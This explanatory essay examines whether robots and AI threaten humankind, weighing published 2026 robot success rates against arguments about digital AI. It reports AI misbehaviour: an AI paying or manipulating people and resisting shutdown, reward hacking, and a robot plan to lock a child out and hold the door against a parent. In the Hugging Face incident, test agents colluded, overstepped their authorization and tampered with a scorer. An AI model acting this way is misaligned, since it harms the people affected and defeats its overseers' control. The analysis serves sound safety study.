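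This does not refute the claim about robots. Present robots might pose no threat at all, and people reassured by that would be overlooking the threat from other machines.

The Future of Life Institute argues that a superhuman AI whose goals conflict with people's "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection". Even if robots were physically impossible, a very rich and clever AI could pay or manipulate people to do what it wants without their knowing it.

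Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) would very probably kill everyone. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. An AI with internet access can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do, and it can get people to help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or just asking them. If it wanted robots, it could hack into them or persuade someone to hand over control. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect it might not need any, because a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory could be enough.

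They also give some early examples of people acting on what AI systems produce. When OpenAI switched off its chatbot model GPT-4o, many users demanded its return, although the model had only flattered them and had not tried to recruit anyone. Another language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. These cases show that people will do things because of what a program writes, but they are weak evidence that people would carry on if the task were dangerous or the police tried to stop them.

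Bengio makes a similar argument without requiring an AI that surpasses people at everything. He thinks an AI that had mastered "language but not robotics" could still do serious harm by forming emotional bonds with people and then influencing or paying them. He suggests organised criminals would take well-paid jobs without knowing the client was an AI. He told WNYC Studios much the same about systems connected to the internet, but said this could become catastrophic if the system were smarter than humans.

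Russell still leaves a role for robots. In the Aventine interview he advises people to imagine AI as a "global intelligence utility", available everywhere like electricity, rather than "a humanoid robot with a very big brain inside". Users might pay a small rent for its "physical appendages" when they needed something moved. In this picture a robot is an accessory, and we can infer little from its clumsiness about the intelligence that directs it.

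Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that the threat does not depend on superintelligence, which may never exist, because human-level AI would be enough. Suppose a company trains a system that can do roughly what a person working remotely can do. Training takes far more computing power than running the finished system, so he estimates that the same computing power could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He thinks we should worry about these systems for the same reason we would worry about that many skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

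Karnofsky leaves aside why the copies would want to do this, or why they would cooperate. He admits that people could unplug the servers, but expects a large population of AI systems to find a way around that, such as persuading human allies to rent servers for them. The estimate therefore concerns how powerful such systems could be if they turned on people, not how likely they are to do so.

Bengio proposes a rough way to put a probability on the whole chain of events. Let A be the event that within ten years people know how to build a superhuman AI that a medium-sized company could afford. If so, someone may instruct it to do something catastrophic (B), or may instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned (C). D is the event that existing defences protect people anyway. The probability of catastrophe is then approximately

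P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

If B and C are independent, the part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them happens. With invented values of 50% for A, B and C and 80% for D, the result is 7.5%. If the defences worked 99% of the time instead, the result would be less than 0.4%.

Nothing in the formula refers to robots. B does not require an AI that chooses its own goals, because a person supplies the goal. The argument is therefore compatible with the view that machines have no purposes of their own, although C allows for an AI that develops harmful subgoals while carrying out an instruction.

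However, the formula refers to the future, as do most statements of this argument. In 2023 Bengio wrote that ChatGPT was not yet dangerous in this way, and he gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for the arrival of superhuman AI. Someone who says only that robots are no threat today can agree with him.

### Work that still needs human hands

An AI system without robots would still need people to supply its chips and electricity and to carry out repairs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI could do without this help. Cotra expects that point to come sooner than Lee does, but she says that reaching it seems to be a requirement for AI to carry out the full extinction of humanity. An AI that killed everyone before then would soon lose its power supply.

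Lee gives examples to show how much work is involved. Somebody has to climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect them. If the system needs something from a mine in Chile, and robots can do 99% of the work there, a person still has to be there for the other 1%. Much of the necessary knowledge also isn't written down. Thousands of people in Taiwan's chip factories know which settings a particular machine needs, and Lee thinks that if the industry's whole workforce vanished, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production from textbooks. Cotra replies that companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on exactly this kind of knowledge.

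Russell's coffee robot example supports the counter-reply. If an AI would prevent people from switching it off because it cannot finish its task once it is off, it should also protect the people who run the power station. But an AI whose only task was to release a lethal virus would no longer need the power station after releasing it. An AI might also misjudge how much it depended on people.

An AI that needs people could also still control them. Cotra asks Lee about a society in which an AI directs human workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee agrees that this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, although he hopes nobody would put up with it. If the workers could not refuse, humankind would survive but lose control. Cotra suggests the AI would need thousands of workers, while Lee suggests tens of millions. Lee's figure is more reassuring, because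 tens of millions of people scattered across the world's mines and power lines could more easily refuse.

Robots become relevant again because AI depends on human workers. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research organisation for the safety of physical AI, write that digital intelligence "acts on the physical world only through human hands", whereas robots act on it directly. This is slightly overstated, since a program can open a valve over a network without anyone's hands, but people built the valve and will have to mend it. The limits of robots therefore restrict AI in one important respect, because they prevent it from replacing the people it relies on. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that robots could make a difference, and warn that the longer AI takes to become smart, the more robots there will be for it to take over.

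### Where the three positions part

| Question | Robots cannot think, so they are no threat | Machines can do harm without thought | AI does not need robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a threat to humankind require a machine that chooses its own goals? | Yes | No, a person's order or mistake could be enough | No, a person could supply the harmful goal |
| Does the clumsiness of robots protect people? | Yes, for now | Only from harm that takes skilled hands | No, because AI can pay or trick people into acting for it |
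| Where does the main danger lie? | In accidents and weapons, but not in a robot uprising | With the people who make, own or hijack robots | In very capable AI systems and whatever they can reach |
| What scale of harm is at issue? | Harm to individuals and perhaps mass casualties | Harm to individuals and mass casualties, with a threat to humankind possible in principle | A threat to humankind, mostly from future systems |
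| What is the main objection? | Something that chooses nothing could still threaten humankind | A hazard is not a threat to humankind | AI still needs people for electricity, chips and repairs |
| Which facts would help to settle it? | Whether robots, or the models that direct them, set their own goals | How many robots one fault or order could turn on people, and how fast people could stop them | How far AI can get people to act for it, and when it could manage without them |

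## What robots can do today without human help

Brooks and Goldberg base their arguments on tasks that robots cannot do, such as tying a sneaker or finding an object in a bag by touch. During 2026 Google and several academic groups published figures for what their robots can do, mostly as success rates, meaning the share of trials in which a robot completes a defined task. A success rate measures only performance in that test, so a robot that puts plates in a rack 90% of the time may be unable to open a jar.

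People also choose the task for each trial, lay out the objects and give the instruction. "Without human help" therefore means only that nobody controls the robot between the instruction and the result.

### Google's tests of July 2026

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, the family of models behind the watering-can errand, on 30 July 2026 and published eleven success rates with it. *Gemini Robotics 2: what DeepMind's own numbers show* (Alicia Kirana Utomo, 2026) reproduces them all. The figures are Google's own. The same version of the action model controlled every machine in the table: Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2, with two kinds of hand, and the Franka Duo, a pair of arms with two-fingered grippers.

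| Task | Robot | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Precise insertion | Franka Duo, two-fingered gripper | 89.6% |
| Sorting assorted tools into sets | Franka Duo, two-fingered gripper | 78.9% |
| General picking and placing | Franka Duo, two-fingered gripper | 74.2% |
| Picking something up from a shelf | Apollo 2, using its whole body | 76.3% |
| Picking something up from a table | Apollo 2, using its whole body | 68.4% |
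| Picking something up from the floor | Apollo 2, using its whole body | 45.7% |
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Apollo 2, five-fingered hand | 92% |
| Tying a trash bag | Apollo 2, five-fingered hand | 44% |
| Sealing a ziplock bag | Apollo 2, five-fingered hand | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | Apollo 2, five-fingered hand | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | Apollo 2, five-fingered hand | 32% |

The gripper succeeded in 74% to 90% of its trials, while the five-fingered hand succeeded in 32% to 44% on four of its five household tasks. Utomo concludes that the extra degrees of freedom made the robot worse at fine work. The table can't establish that, because the two machines did different tasks. The gripper was not tested on tying a trash bag, for example.

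Removing and inserting a light bulb are fairer tasks to compare, since the robot, the hand and the object stay the same. The robot succeeds 92% of the time at removing a bulb, which requires gripping it and continuing to turn it. Its success rate drops to 36% for inserting one, which requires lining up the thread and holding the alignment while turning.

Utomo's copy of the chart doesn't give trial counts, but all five rates for the five-fingered hand are multiples of 4%, which is what 25 trials of each task would produce. If the robot did attempt each task 25 times, it removed the bulb 23 times and inserted it 9 times, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The difference between tying a bag (11 times) and using a dustpan (8 times) could easily be due to chance.

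Google acknowledges in a caption on its chart that "multi-finger dexterous manipulation remains challenging". Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, admits that the robots still have to get faster. In The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, Kanishka Rao, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, called true dexterity a distant goal and said that robots learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes.

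Other companies disclose less. When Utomo looked for similar figures in August 2026, the humanoid maker Figure had published no success percentages, and Tesla had not named the model that controls its humanoid. Physical Intelligence, which develops models for robots, charted its results only against an earlier system. Figure has a four-minute video of its robot dealing with a dishwasher, which is good evidence that the robot can do the task but not of how often it succeeds.

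### A humanoid on a Mercedes-Benz line

Google announced the next version on 10 November 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model. Its best-known result comes from Mercedes-Benz factories in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, where Apollo 2 robots sorted parts on active production lines, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026). The robots took loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in trays in the order the cars needed them, a job known as kitting. Google reports a success rate of 96%.

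According to a Chinese news report, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), Google described the trial as a proof of concept and did not say how long the task took, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line was moving.

Nobody outside the project can tell how precise the 96% success rate is without knowing the number of attempts. If the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. If they succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the plausible range would be about 95–97%.

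It is also unclear what counts as an attempt. If an attempt is one bracket, a robot that places a bracket every thirty seconds (a hypothetical pace) makes about five mistakes an hour. If an attempt is a whole tray of ten brackets, the robot is much more reliable, placing each bracket correctly about 99.6% of the time.

Some press coverage overstated the result. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) opens by claiming that robots can learn more than 200 new tasks and carry them out in real factories with 96% success, but the 200 tasks were laboratory tests and the 96% was for one task. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* says the robots "assembled" car components, but they only put them in trays.

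The coverage gives only relative gains for the 200 laboratory tasks, which include serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. The new model's success rate was 30% to 100% higher than that of earlier versions, depending on the type of task, and it worked 20% to 30% faster. A success rate can rise by 30% only if it starts below about 77%, and it can double only if it starts at 50% or less, so the earlier models had been failing fairly often. Google's description would fit both a task that went from 40% to 52% and one that went from 40% to 80%, so the new model may still fail often at some tasks.

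Tying the bow does weaken Goldberg's remark about sneakers, although a ribbon on a stationary box is easier to tie than a lace on a foot. In July, Google said it was still working towards human-level dexterity. Google DeepMind now claims on its product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, that the new model "unlocks human-level dexterity", but it offers no measurement in support. A test of that claim would have people do the same tasks with the same time limit, and the reported results include no such comparison.

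Sorting brackets is easier than tying a bag, and the robots had practised it, so the difference between July's 32–44% and the 96% should not be read as four months of progress, either. Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said the models improved markedly over a few weeks of additional training and lost very little performance when they moved to the factory.

*Where autonomy works*, from the research institute Epoch AI, ranks robot abilities by readiness, from "significant limits in lab", through "validated in lab" and "pilot deployment", to "production deployment", which requires proven economic value as well as acceptable safety and quality. On the published evidence, the Mercedes-Benz trial is a pilot deployment at best. The older machines around it, each repeating one job, are already in production deployment.

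### Results from academic laboratories

Academic groups usually report their trials more fully. In *CHAMP*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 2,298 hours of human and robot movement and tested it on a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid robot. In simulation it completed 178 of 210 trials (84.8%), while the best of six competing systems completed 130. On seven tasks with the real robot it succeeded 91.4% of the time, which would match 64 successes in 70 trials. If there were 70 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between roughly 82% and 96%.

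Success rates varied considerably between tasks. In simulation, the robot closed a door in 29 of 30 trials but bent down and handed something over in only 23. The real robot succeeded at a longer task, serving popcorn, 70% of the time, compared with 40% for the best competitor.

In *Robo-Harness K1*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let general-purpose models, including Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, operate a robot arm by calling software tools, much as such models call a search engine, instead of training a model to produce movements. The model can use one tool to find a bowl in the camera image and another to measure how far away it is. Software then converts the bowl's pixel position and distance into a point in the room. The model sends a movement command (local corrections are limited to 3 centimetres in each direction), receives a new image and measures again.

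On 60 simulated tasks, these measuring tools raised Gemini's success rate from 16.7% to 71.7% and Astra's from 63.3% to 93.3%. Gemini had usually interpreted the scene correctly even without the tools. In one trial it named the correct bowl and plate but could not judge the bowl's position, and it swept the gripper back and forth across 14 centimetres while trying to centre it over the bowl.

Li and colleagues also tested a real robot arm, which succeeded in eight of nine concluded trials. This is encouraging, but with so few trials, an arm that works two times in three would have about a 14% chance of doing at least as well.

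### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the spread in these rates comes from practice on the exact task. Han and colleagues tuned their model separately for each task, using demonstrations that people recorded by steering the robot with a headset and handheld controllers. Google's bracket sorters had extra weeks of training. According to UA.News, Parada told reporters that developers must choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do a wide range of tasks. July's lower rates came from a single model that had to do every task in the table.

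Li and colleagues trained a small model on 107 successful episodes. It succeeded in 44.2% of attempts at familiar tasks with the objects in new starting positions, but in only 13.9% of attempts (5 of 36) at tasks it had not been trained on. OpenVLA, a well-known vision-language-action model trained on the same episodes, succeeded in 30.2% of attempts at the familiar tasks and none at the new ones.

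A robot can also be good at one task because engineers spent years on it. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) uses walking through doors as the benchmark for a decade of work at IHMC, an American robotics laboratory. The work began with the teleoperated robots of a 2014–2015 DARPA competition and reached fully automatic, repeatable door crossings in 2026.

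New surroundings can lower a robot's success rate almost as much as new tasks. On RoboTwin, a set of simulated jobs for two-armed robots, an action model called π0 succeeded in 64.1% of trials under easy conditions and 23.0% when the lighting, textures, clutter and table height varied. Gemini with the measuring tools succeeded in 32% under easy conditions and 28% under varied ones. Li and colleagues suggest that it coped with the change because it could measure the scene afresh. A household is closer to the varied conditions, since people move the furniture.

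This is a reason to distrust high scores on familiar tests. Utomo quotes a developer of such models who says that nearly every system now gets about 95% on a popular test called LIBERO, and that most companies have their own benchmarks anyway. LIBERO-PRO, a version of it with altered layouts and tasks, is far less kind. Of the action models that Li and colleagues list for it, the best averages 12.8% and several score zero. (Those scores come from other groups' trials under somewhat different rules.)

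Robots also struggle with contact between objects. Li and colleagues' Gemini system succeeded in every trial of stacking and lifting simulated cubes, on three arms. It fitted a nut in about half its trials, and it passed an object from one hand to the other only 5% of the time, because it could not coordinate releasing the object with one hand and gripping it securely with the other. Brooks thinks robots need touch for this kind of problem. Infobae reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 was trained partly on 5,000 hours of touch data from a Chinese dataset, so at least one large company seems to be addressing his complaint.

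Simulated tests can overstate or understate what a robot can do. They leave out worn gears, slippery floors and dead batteries, and they may also leave out the time a robot takes to decide. In Li and colleagues' main tests, the simulated world paused whenever the model was observing or reasoning. Gemini made about 35 decisions per episode, so the scene on a real table would have had about 35 chances to change while the model was deciding. A simulation can also be harder than reality if its designers vary the scene a lot. Han and colleagues' humanoid did better in reality than in simulation, though on a different set of tasks.

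Google uses simulation in a way that avoids some of these problems. Its general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon builds a detailed digital copy of a scene from real camera recordings and generates thousands of practice runs in it, which Google combines with real demonstrations. The model also helps researchers work out from video why a task failed. Infobae reports that robots now learn new tasks in weeks instead of months. Somebody still has to decide what the robot should practise, but if Infobae is right, the gap between practised and unpractised tasks matters less than it did, because learning a new task takes less time.

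Another comparison separates planning from movement. Google had its July planning model direct a real robot, a simulated robot and a person operating a robot by remote control. Utomo reports that the jobs succeeded 60.0% of the time with the real robot, 42.9% with the simulated robot and 74.0% with the person. Utomo reasons that the person did 14 points better than the real robot by making up for vague instructions and recovering from bad grasps. About a quarter of the jobs failed even with a person at the controls, so better movement alone would not have prevented all the failures.

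### From one task to a day's work

A household chore or a factory shift consists of many steps. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one failure ruins the job, then a job with *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 96% per step, a ten-step job succeeds 66% of the time and a fifty-step job 13% of the time.

Retrying failed steps makes a long job much more likely to succeed. If the robot notices every failure and retries the step once, it fails a step only when both attempts fail. A job of *n* steps then succeeds with probability [1 − (1 − *p*)²]ⁿ, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt at a step succeeds. If *p* is 0.96, a 50-step job succeeds 92% of the time.

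| Success per step | Ten steps, no retries | Fifty steps, no retries | Fifty steps, each failure noticed and retried once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 61% |
| 96% | 66% | 13% | 92% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 99.5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

To complete fifty steps without retries 95% of the time, a robot must succeed at each step about 99.9% of the time. Rao told reporters that closing the last 4% in repetitive work would be difficult. That gap also determines whether someone has to stand next to the machine.

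The figure of 92% assumes that the robot always notices its failures. If it notices only a share *d* of them, the probability becomes [*p* + (1 − *p*)*dp*]ⁿ. Google's July planning model judged from video whether a task had succeeded with an accuracy of 82.4%. If it catches the same share of failures, fifty steps succeed about 66% of the time. (Accuracy also covers successes that the model mistakes for failures, so this is only a rough guide. A robot that thinks it has failed when it hasn't may take apart something it has just put together.)

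Other models are worse at detecting their own failures. Without the measuring tools, Gemini 3.7 Flash declared the task complete in a third of the episodes it had failed. A robot that missed a third of its failures would get through fifty steps 48% of the time.

Planning models are better at some related skills than others. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the July model finds the moment at which an event happens in a video with 91.3% accuracy, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. According to Utomo, the model correctly identified which of five stages of a task the robot had reached only 57.4% of the time, which was still the best score of any model in the comparison. A robot that loses track of its progress can skip a step or repeat it, and the simple formula includes neither error.

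The formula also assumes that each attempt is independent of the last. In practice a robot often fails twice for the same reason, such as a reflection that interferes with its camera. Li and colleagues describe a simulated robot trying to put down a plate. Its last corrections produced only 26% and 10% of the commanded movement, and the plate stayed 6.7 centimetres out of line. The error was visible in the measurements, but the model kept issuing the same sort of correction until time ran out.

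Dependence between steps sometimes makes a robot more likely to finish a job than the formula predicts. Imagine a robot that works perfectly on 96% of days and fails at everything on the other 4%, perhaps because of the sunlight. Its average success rate per step is 96%, but it completes a fifty-step job 96% of the time, where the formula predicts 13%. Retrying doesn't help, because on a bad day the second attempt fails too. So when failures cluster, the estimate without retries is too low, and retrying helps less than the formula implies. A robot can also cause its own next step to fail, for example by leaving a bracket crooked so that the following one doesn't fit, and then even the estimate without retries may be too high.

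A robot can retry some failed actions, such as reaching for a bracket, but it can't undo others, such as dropping and breaking a glass. Cleaning up the glass would require sweeping, and the robot's success rate with a dustpan is 32%.

It is also unclear whether the Mercedes-Benz figure already includes retries. Infobae reports that the robot corrected gaps in the trays by itself. If Google counted a corrected tray as a success, 96% is the success rate after corrections, and applying the retry formula to it would count retries twice.

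Whether robots could manage without people depends mostly on whether they can do long jobs. Running a power station or a chip factory takes thousands of steps a day, many of them different from the previous day's. The published success rates are for single tasks or short sequences, in places that people prepared. They support Brooks's view that robots still depend heavily on people. They are much less reassuring about a machine that can do harm in a single step, because at a 96% success rate it would complete that step almost every time.

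### How often people step in

The time between interventions, which the farm-robot scale uses, is often more useful than a success rate, because in a workplace somebody usually has to fix the problem after a failure. At an assumed pace of one bracket every thirty seconds, a robot that places 96% of brackets correctly and cannot recover from its failures needs help about every twelve minutes. That puts it somewhere between the machine whose operator follows it along the crop row and the one whose operator stays nearby, and far from working an unattended shift.

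One person can look after several robots even if they fail often. If each problem takes two minutes to fix, one person could in theory look after six such robots, though in practice two of them would often get stuck at once. If the robots failed a tenth as often, the same person could look after sixty. Remote help makes unreliable robots worth using, but it can also make a fleet look more autonomous than it is to someone who sees only one robot on the street.

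Parada describes a test of whether the planning model in Google's July system can predict that a task is impossible and request human help when it is uncertain. Designing for human help is sensible, and a robot that requests it at the right moment may be more useful than one that fails less often but never requests it. However, "autonomous" is a poor description of the whole operation, since the person who responds does part of the work.

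Robotaxis are much closer than humanoids to working without human help. They carry paying passengers through ordinary traffic all day with nobody at the wheel. But driving is easier in one respect, because a car has to avoid touching things, while a humanoid has to handle them correctly. Robotaxis still need people for some physical tasks. Waymo, for example, pays gig workers to close car doors, because an open door keeps the car from driving on.

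### Speed, servers, batteries and repairs

Robots are slow even at the tasks they complete. The Next Web describes the July robots pausing to work out moves that a person makes without thinking. The new model improves on this by 20% to 30%, but without the original times nobody can compare it with a human worker. One of Utomo's sources, a commenter who had watched the videos, said that the same sort of robot moves much faster when a person pilots it. If that is right, the motors are not the reason it is slow.

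Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, UA.News reports, and part of the delay comes from sending camera images to a data centre and commands back to the robot. According to Utomo, the live version of the July planning model accepts at most one image a second. Someone walking at an ordinary pace covers well over a metre in that time. The faster controllers on the robot still keep it upright, but the layer that interprets the scene may be using an image of a person who has since moved.

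A robot's dependence on a company's servers gives people some control in principle, because the robot stops being useful when the company cuts it off. Google's smaller model runs on the robot itself, which removes that dependence. Parada says the model adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

Batteries also limit how long a robot can work without help. If a humanoid runs for an hour or two, as Aylett and Vargas estimated, an eight-hour shift takes four to eight charges, and according to Brooks, a person has to handle each one. Engineers can avoid this by plugging in a robot that works in one place, but such a robot has little use for legs.

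Published success rates mostly leave out wear and breakdowns. On the two-armed simulated jobs, Li and colleagues excluded 18 of their 200 planned runs because they failed to start. That is reasonable in a study of how well a model controls a robot, but a factory manager would count those runs as failures, which would make the success rates about a tenth lower.

A humanoid's hands are an obvious place for it to break because they hit things. Apollo 2's hand has 22 degrees of freedom and is roughly the size of a person's. A torn fingertip or stripped gear doesn't heal as skin does, so the robot needs a technician and a spare part. Replacing a finger takes dexterity because the small screws have to be lined up, and the five-fingered robot that Google tested in July got a light bulb into its socket about one time in three.

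## Whether the AI models that direct robots set goals of their own

People chose the task in all these trials, so the success rates can't show whether a robot could choose its own. If it could, it would most likely do so through its planning model.

### What a planning model decides

An earlier version of Google's planning model runs on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 gives robots a sharper brain*, the model can use Google Search and a vision-language-action model. To read a pressure gauge, it zooms in on the dial and writes code to work out the proportions. It zooms in without being told to, but a person gave Spot the task of inspecting the gauge.

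Li and colleagues put this division into a formula for their robot arm. At each decision, the model picks a tool *u* and the settings *a* for that tool according to

(*u*, *a*) ~ π(· | *g*, *o*, *c*).

Here π is the model's rule for choosing, *g* is the instruction, *o* is the current data from the cameras and the robot's own sensors, and *c* is the record of the job so far. Everything to the right of the bar is input. In 180 simulated episodes, Gemini 3.7 Flash made 6,282 of these decisions, none of which could replace *g*. About two-thirds were movements and a quarter were measurements.

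The model can still set intermediate goals. Each tool call comes with a short note of the evidence, the intended motion and the expected result. In one trial, GPT-6 Astra checked its grip on a bowl without being asked, lifting it 25 millimetres before carrying it to the plate.

Planning models also decide when to stop. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), the models that ran a two-armed robot could declare a task done or give it up. They could refuse an unsafe task by giving it up, provided that they explained why. Google's July model can ask a person for help instead.

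### Subgoals that nobody intended

A subgoal is something a system tries to bring about because it helps with another goal. Some are harmless, such as checking the grip on a bowl. Harmful subgoals usually serve the goal as someone wrote it but not as they meant it, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing the task. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), this happens because either the scoring rule leaves out something the designers cared about or the surroundings contain a shortcut they forgot to block.

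Suppose a family asks a humanoid robot to have the living-room floor clear of toys at six o'clock, when guests arrive. A three-year-old is playing there. The planning model compares three plans by how likely each is to leave the floor clear at six (the numbers are invented). Tidying once at five has a 30% chance, because the child will probably get the toys out again. Tidying continuously until six has a 70% chance. Tidying, leading the child into the hall and holding the door shut has a 97% chance.

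If nothing else counts, the model picks the closed door. Keeping the child out is now a subgoal, one the family never asked for and would be horrified by. The robot doesn't dislike the child, and comparing three numbers requires no consciousness or free will. If a parent pushes at the door, the same comparison favours holding it shut, because an open door lets the child back in.

The family could penalize any plan that shuts the child out. A penalty of more than 27 percentage points would make continuous tidying the better choice. But they would have to anticipate such a plan, and they might not anticipate toys being pushed under the sofa, where the robot's camera can't see them.

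Real planning models usually write plans in words rather than working from a table of probabilities, and they have learned from human writing that people don't lock toddlers out of the living room. This makes the example less likely, but models don't always act on what they have learned. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that leading models, without special training for the tasks, scored well on the visible objective while doing worse on hidden safety goals.

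Checking the wording of an instruction doesn't show whether a robot's plan for carrying it out is safe. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) gives the example of telling a robot to put down a knife because a child is nearby. The request is harmless and even mentions the danger, yet the robot could carry it out by leaving the knife on a low table. The paper therefore tests the plan, using tasks that specify both the goal and which actions are dangerous.

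More dexterity wouldn't fix a bad plan, either. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) defines misalignment as robot behaviour that violates people's values even when the user meant well, and distinguishes bad plans from bad movements. A robot that crushes a bag of chips while picking it up has a sensible plan but grips too hard. The robot at the living-room door has a bad plan, which more dexterity would only help it carry out.

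Language models sometimes game their instructions in ordinary use. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) used eight test settings, including one in which a model could reach its sales quota by logging an invalid sale. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the experiments, describes the evidence on reward hacking as consistent but weak. In one of the two studies it covers, models rewrote their own reward functions less than 1% of the time, and only after artificial training on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat. But further training did not eliminate the behaviour.

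### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long series of actions with software tools. During the test, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

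OpenAI had put about 1,200 agents in separate environments. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, reports that they communicated anyway and helped each other cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators read the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked and found that agents most often joined to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick or tamper with it. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model the investigators call "highly-persistent", and about 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

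People gave the agents the test, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. The agent that started the cheating had concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately. Breaking into Hugging Face was a subgoal of getting a good score, much as holding the door was a subgoal of getting a clear floor. The agents had no lives to sustain, so Aleksander's charge of a category error doesn't apply to this explanation.

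A reader of a Planned Obsolescence essay about the incident explained it similarly, saying that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that hiding information became a useful way to do it. The agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer, and Greenblatt observed that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, which supports this explanation.

This explanation fits some agents less well. They deliberately ended their own runs to gather information about the scorer for the other agents, which is odd if they were only trying to complete their own tasks. They may have had little to lose, since agents that had seen an answer obtained by cheating believed they would be disqualified anyway. Even so, working for a group is further from the original instruction than cheating on one's own test.

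The agents did not all behave alike. A passage quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* describes one agent that called another's actions malicious and refused to take part.

Nobody outside OpenAI has established what caused the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for independent investigations into, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced it. Other developers can probably avoid the behaviour if it came from a quirk of one training run, but if it comes from rewarding models for persisting with hard tasks, any capable planning model could have the same fault, including those that direct robots.

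OpenAI has since built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it attacks anything beyond its authorized target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the public version's safeguards, did this 48% of the time, and Astra never did. This suggests that training can reduce the problem. But the figures are the company's own, and a test based on one past incident is a poor guide to the next, which may differ.

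### General-purpose models in charge of robots

Robots increasingly run on the same models as software agents, so the agents' behaviour could in principle carry over to robots. Several groups have used general-purpose models to control real machines, mainly to test how well the models perform.

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) gave six language models control of a small wheeled robot at Andon Labs, an AI testing company. The robot had no arms, so the tasks mostly tested planning. Its job was to find a delivery of butter and take it to somebody. Each model could drive and turn the robot, take photographs, look at a map and send messages. Each model tried every task five times, and three people who did not know the building did the same tasks remotely with the same tools.

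| Task | Average of six models | Best model on that task | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which one holds the butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| The whole delivery | 27% | 40% | 100% |

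Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, scoring 40%, compared with 95% for the people. Google's planning model at the time, which had extra training for robots, scored only 27%. The samples are small (67% means two people out of three), and all six models are now out of date.

The failures are still evidence about goals. In one run, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and left for its charging dock six seconds later, having treated arrival as delivery. On another occasion, a model trying to warn people about some stairs drove its robot closer to photograph the stairs, and the robot fell off the edge. Sharrock and colleagues sort the failures into tool use, spatial reasoning, social understanding, vision and small movements, none of which involves a robot pursuing some other purpose.

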